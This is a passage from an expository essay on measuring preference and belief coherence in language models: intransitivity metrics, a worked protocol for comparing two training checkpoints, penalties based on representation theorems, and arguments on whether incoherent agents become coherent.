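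The Kemeny version is useful because real data contain many undecided pairs, and how the researcher records them can determine whether the preferences look intransitive. Suppose a model chooses a over b in 24 of 40 answers, b over c in 24 of 40, and a over c in 28 of 40. Only the last result differs significantly from 50%. If the researcher codes the other two as ties, the model counts as indifferent between a and b and between b and c but prefers a to c, which violates transitivity. If the researcher codes them as gaps, there is no contradiction. An agent with the ranking abc and some noise would produce rates like these, so gaps are the safer choice.

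Best-fit error is easy to calculate, but it depends on both incoherence and the shape of the noise. Unequal noise may explain some of the violations that Chawla and colleagues found, so training could improve the fit merely by making the noise more even. Decisiveness, which comes from the same kind of fit, doesn't distinguish indifference from cycles. *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) calculated decisiveness on a fixed list of 500 items before and after training models on documents describing an invented reality. For Qwen3-14B, decisiveness fell from 65% to 33%. The paper rightly distinguishes a change in what a model prefers from a loss of consistency, but weaker preferences could also produce this fall.

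The rate of sure loss suits probabilities, where it is exact and easy to compute for moderate numbers of events. It can't be applied to the holiday preferences unless the model has also said how much it would pay for each swap. Budget indices supply amounts of money but cover a narrow kind of choice. Older budget tests also leave little room for improvement, since GPT-3.5 already averaged more than 0.997 on the efficiency index in problems with two goods. In the sharing experiment, 9% of subjects violated the axiom but only 3% had an efficiency index below 1, because the index ignores exact ties.

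The full Jeffrey-Bolker distance is too hard to compute for routine use, but a small part of it makes a good spot check. The evaluator picks A and B that exclude each other, then asks the model to compare A, B and "A or B" in pairs. Leaving ties aside, there are eight possible sets of answers. Two are cyclic, four rank "A or B" first or last, and only the two that rank it in the middle pass. Answers chosen by coin toss therefore fail 75% of the time, compared with 25% for the triad test, which also takes three questions. The check works only if the model understands "A or B" as news and not as an offer of a choice.

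### A protocol for two checkpoints

A developer with two checkpoints could proceed as follows. The numbers are only examples.

1. Write 40 options, many of them close in value, and two wordings for each. Keep them out of the training data. Forty options make 780 pairs.
2. Ask each checkpoint about every pair 20 times, ten times with each set of wordings, and split each ten equally between the two orders of presentation. This takes 15,600 answers per checkpoint. Count refusals and other unusable answers separately.
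3. Record a preference when one option wins at least 15 of the 20 answers, and a gap otherwise. Coin tosses reach this threshold on about 4% of pairs, or 32 of the 780.
4. Find the fewest recorded preferences that must be reversed to remove all cycles. If the solver can't finish, use the best ranking found as an upper bound and the number of disjoint cycles as a lower bound.
5. Estimate the chance level by giving the recorded preferences random directions and finding the fewest reversals again. Repeat this many times and divide the real figure by the average.
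6. Estimate the effect of noise. Start with the best ranking and make every pair's choice rate agree with it, without changing its distance from 50%. Simulate 20 new answers per pair and repeat steps 3 and 4.
7. Draw 20 of the 40 options at random, calculate the result for both checkpoints on those options, and record the difference. Repeat this 1,000 times to see how much the difference depends on which options are in the list.

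The threshold in step 3 is a matter of judgement. *Do large language models rank moral values?* explains that variable choices don't show that an agent is irrational, but that they require a standard for how large a majority counts as a preference. Trying a second threshold, such as 17 of 20, will show whether the trend depends on the choice of threshold.

The bounds in step 4 can be enough to show whether the distance rose or fell. If the earlier checkpoint needs between 58 and 64 reversals and the later one needs between 40 and 45, the distance has fallen by at least 13. Step 7 needs no bounds because a computer can find the exact distance for 20 options.

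Step 7 uses the same options for both checkpoints because some options are hard to compare for any model. If a draw contains many of them, both scores get worse, but the difference between them changes less than either score. Half of the list is a convenient size because averages over random halves vary about as much as averages over fresh lists of 40 would. These draws measure only the variation due to the choice of options. Another training run with a different random seed might give a different trend, so a claim about a training method needs several runs.

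If a checkpoint always picks the first option, each option in a pair will win ten times and lose ten times, so the checkpoint will have no recorded preferences and no contradictions. The chance level in step 5 will also be zero, which makes the ratio undefined. This is the right result for an agent whose choices give no evidence of a ranking. Every report should therefore include the share of pairs with a recorded preference, the size of the position bias, and how often the majority answer changes with the wording. Wang and colleagues likewise report the cycle rate and the strength of preference separately.

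Changes in the share of pairs with a recorded preference can distort the trend in incoherence. As a model becomes more decisive, it records preferences between close options where it previously had none, and these are the preferences most likely to contradict the rest. The model may then seem less coherent only because it has answered harder questions. Repeating the comparison on only the pairs that both checkpoints decided will show whether this has happened.

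A developer can often use fewer queries. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that when a model answers with a single token (one unit of text), its internal scores for the possible answers act as utilities with random noise added. Anyone with access to those scores can get the choice probabilities directly from them instead of sampling ten answers. Models that reason before answering still need repeated queries because their reasoning varies between attempts.

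Their results also include two effects that a pairwise measure, such as a count of cycles, would miss. The 12 models they tested chose between financial assets with perfect or near-perfect transitivity. But how strongly a model preferred an asset could change when that asset moved to another place in the menu, or when the menu gained a third asset that was plainly worse than one already there.

### Using the measures as training penalties

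Andrews proposes using such measures to train models as well as to evaluate them. The proposal relies on representation theorems, which prove that behaviour meets certain conditions exactly when some probabilities, some utility function, or both would produce it. If a model's answers meet all the conditions, there is therefore no further ground for calling those answers inconsistent. Penalties for violating the conditions need no correct answers or human ratings, because a computer can generate the choice problems and check the model's answers against each other.

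Andrews describes three penalties. For stated probabilities, the penalty is the neutral rate of sure loss, from de Finetti's theorem. For purchases, it is 1 minus the efficiency index, from Afriat's theorem. The third, from a 2015 theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, tests beliefs and preferences together. An agent passes if one set of probabilities and one utility function with diminishing or constant returns to money can explain all its bets.

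Suppose a model twice divides a budget between tickets that pay $1 each if it rains and tickets that pay $1 each if it stays dry.

| Budget | Price of rain ticket | Price of dry ticket | Rain tickets bought | Dry tickets bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 60 cents | 40 cents | 12 | 7 |
| $20 | 40 cents | 60 cents | 14 | 24 |

These purchases pass Afriat's test because the larger bundle would have cost $18 at the first prices, which was over the $10 budget, so the model never turned it down. But with the $10 budget, the model bought more rain tickets even though they cost more. An expected-utility maximizer of this kind would do that only if the probability of rain were at least 60%. With the $20 budget, the model bought more dry tickets even though those cost more, which implies that the probability of dry weather is at least 60%, so no single set of probabilities fits both purchases.

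To turn this into a penalty, Andrews ignores differences between payoffs that are too small. At a tolerance of e, one payoff counts as larger than another only if it is still larger when multiplied by e. The penalty is 1 minus the highest e at which the contradictions disappear. In both purchases the smaller number of tickets is 58% of the larger, so the highest e is 0.58 and the penalty is 0.42. For positive payoffs at fixed prices, the penalty has no sudden jumps as the model's choices change, and linear programs can compute it.

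Andrews suggests giving the model a fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, for each batch of questions, because two different characters need not agree. Contradictory answers to two descriptions of the same problem do count as incoherence. A second model could search for problems that expose new contradictions.

Andrews acknowledges that a model could satisfy every condition and still have terrible probabilities and a terrible utility function. Andrews also notes that the third penalty covers only payoffs in money, and that expected utility rules out a preference for known over unknown risks, which some people might want in an AI system. Andrews doesn't train a model on the penalties, so we don't yet know how well they work. One likely difficulty is that the neutral rate reflects only the worst inconsistency, so at any moment, training on it would push a model to correct only that one.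 Staffel's measure would avoid this problem.

### What a low penalty shows after training

Each penalty also has trivial solutions. A model can give every basic outcome the same probability and answer all the questions about events accordingly. It can spend an equal share of its budget on every good, whatever the prices, as someone maximizing the product of the quantities would. It would avoid contradictions this way but might still choose badly everywhere else. Once developers train on a measure, a low value mainly shows that the training worked on questions of that kind.

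Testing on different kinds of question makes the result more informative. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, trained six small models to act on their own beliefs. A model first estimates the probability of an event, such as a student dropping out. It then learns the cost of acting unnecessarily and the cost of failing to act, and should act if the probability is at least

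cost of acting unnecessarily ÷ (cost of acting unnecessarily + cost of failing to act).

If unnecessary support for a student costs $100 and a preventable dropout costs $1,000, the model should intervene whenever it thinks the probability of dropout is above about 9%. Before training, the models often acted against their stated beliefs, and they changed those beliefs when only the costs had changed.

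Yamin and colleagues used 20 subject areas and kept five only for testing. They also left whole ways of describing the decision out of training, such as everything framed as a bet or a trade. Training made the models substantially more coherent, and in many cases the gains carried over to new subjects and descriptions. This transfer is much better evidence of a general skill than a low penalty on familiar problems. But models trained to notice when a cost was missing became worse at deciding when nothing was missing, so a gain in one kind of coherence can come with a loss in another.

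They also allowed for noise in a way that other studies could copy. A model's stated probability varies between attempts, so its belief can appear to shift even if the costs have no effect. If single estimates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and the reference belief is an average of five estimates, noise alone produces an expected gap of about 4.4 points between a single estimate and the reference. Only a larger average gap is evidence that the costs distorted the belief.

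Another option is to leave some measures out of training. Andrews cites a 2025 study in which training models to forecast events accurately also reduced contradictions between their forecasts. Because the training didn't target consistency, the improvement is evidence about what accurate forecasting requires.

A low penalty also doesn't show whether training made the model's old preferences coherent or replaced them. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned a model towards preset levels of risk tolerance, and its choices closely matched each target. Comparing the new ranking with the old preferences distinguishes the two cases. For a model that starts with set X, moving to the alphabetical ranking changes one of its 15 preferences, while moving to the reverse alphabetical ranking changes 14, although both rankings are equally coherent.

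### Does an incoherent agent have a reason to become more coherent?

Without a penalty for incoherence, we should expect coherence to rise only if something else pushes the agent toward it. The usual argument is that an agent will change its preferences if it notices that they cost it money. Katja Grace, the main author of the AI Impacts page, lists four conditions for this: the agent must be able to detect the problem, the likely loss must be large enough to matter, the loss must motivate the agent to become coherent, and the agent must be able to change its own preferences.

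Grace's third condition is the most interesting. The diner with circular pizza preferences lost a penny for nothing, but judged each swap to be either an improvement or a fair price for one. The diner could conclude that the preferences are faulty, or that losing the penny was good because it amounted to a series of good exchanges. Incoherent preferences can support both conclusions, so they don't obviously give the diner a reason to become more coherent rather than less.

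The diner directly prefers keeping the penny to ending up with the same slice without it. But the preferences among the toppings are just as direct, and nothing in the set determines which preference should change. The diner could even stop the loss by ceasing to care about pennies, and the cycle among the toppings would remain. Loss therefore gives an agent a reason to change something, but it is a reason to become coherent only if the agent has some further commitment, such as trusting its preference for money more than its tastes in pizza.

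Pressure to become coherent can also come from outside the system. *Agency and Coherence* argues that coherent agents will seek out and exploit incoherent ones, whereas in an environment without other agents, situations that exploit incoherence arise only by accident. Most machine-learning models train alone, so they face less of this pressure. Their developers can still change them through training, whether or not the model's own reasoning favors the change. But training removes a contradiction only if the contradiction lowers the model's score, and many contradictions may never do so.

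Grace expects that agents under such pressure will usually end up close to where they started, but less conflicted. An agent that treats a red ball as worth anywhere between 10 and 15 blue ones is more likely to settle on about 12 than to acquire a new goal. The protocol can test this. If Grace is right, the later checkpoint's ranking should be among the rankings nearest to the earlier checkpoint's preferences. If losses during training drive the change, cycles among tasks the model performs should disappear before cycles among outcomes it only answers questions about, such as asteroid strikes.
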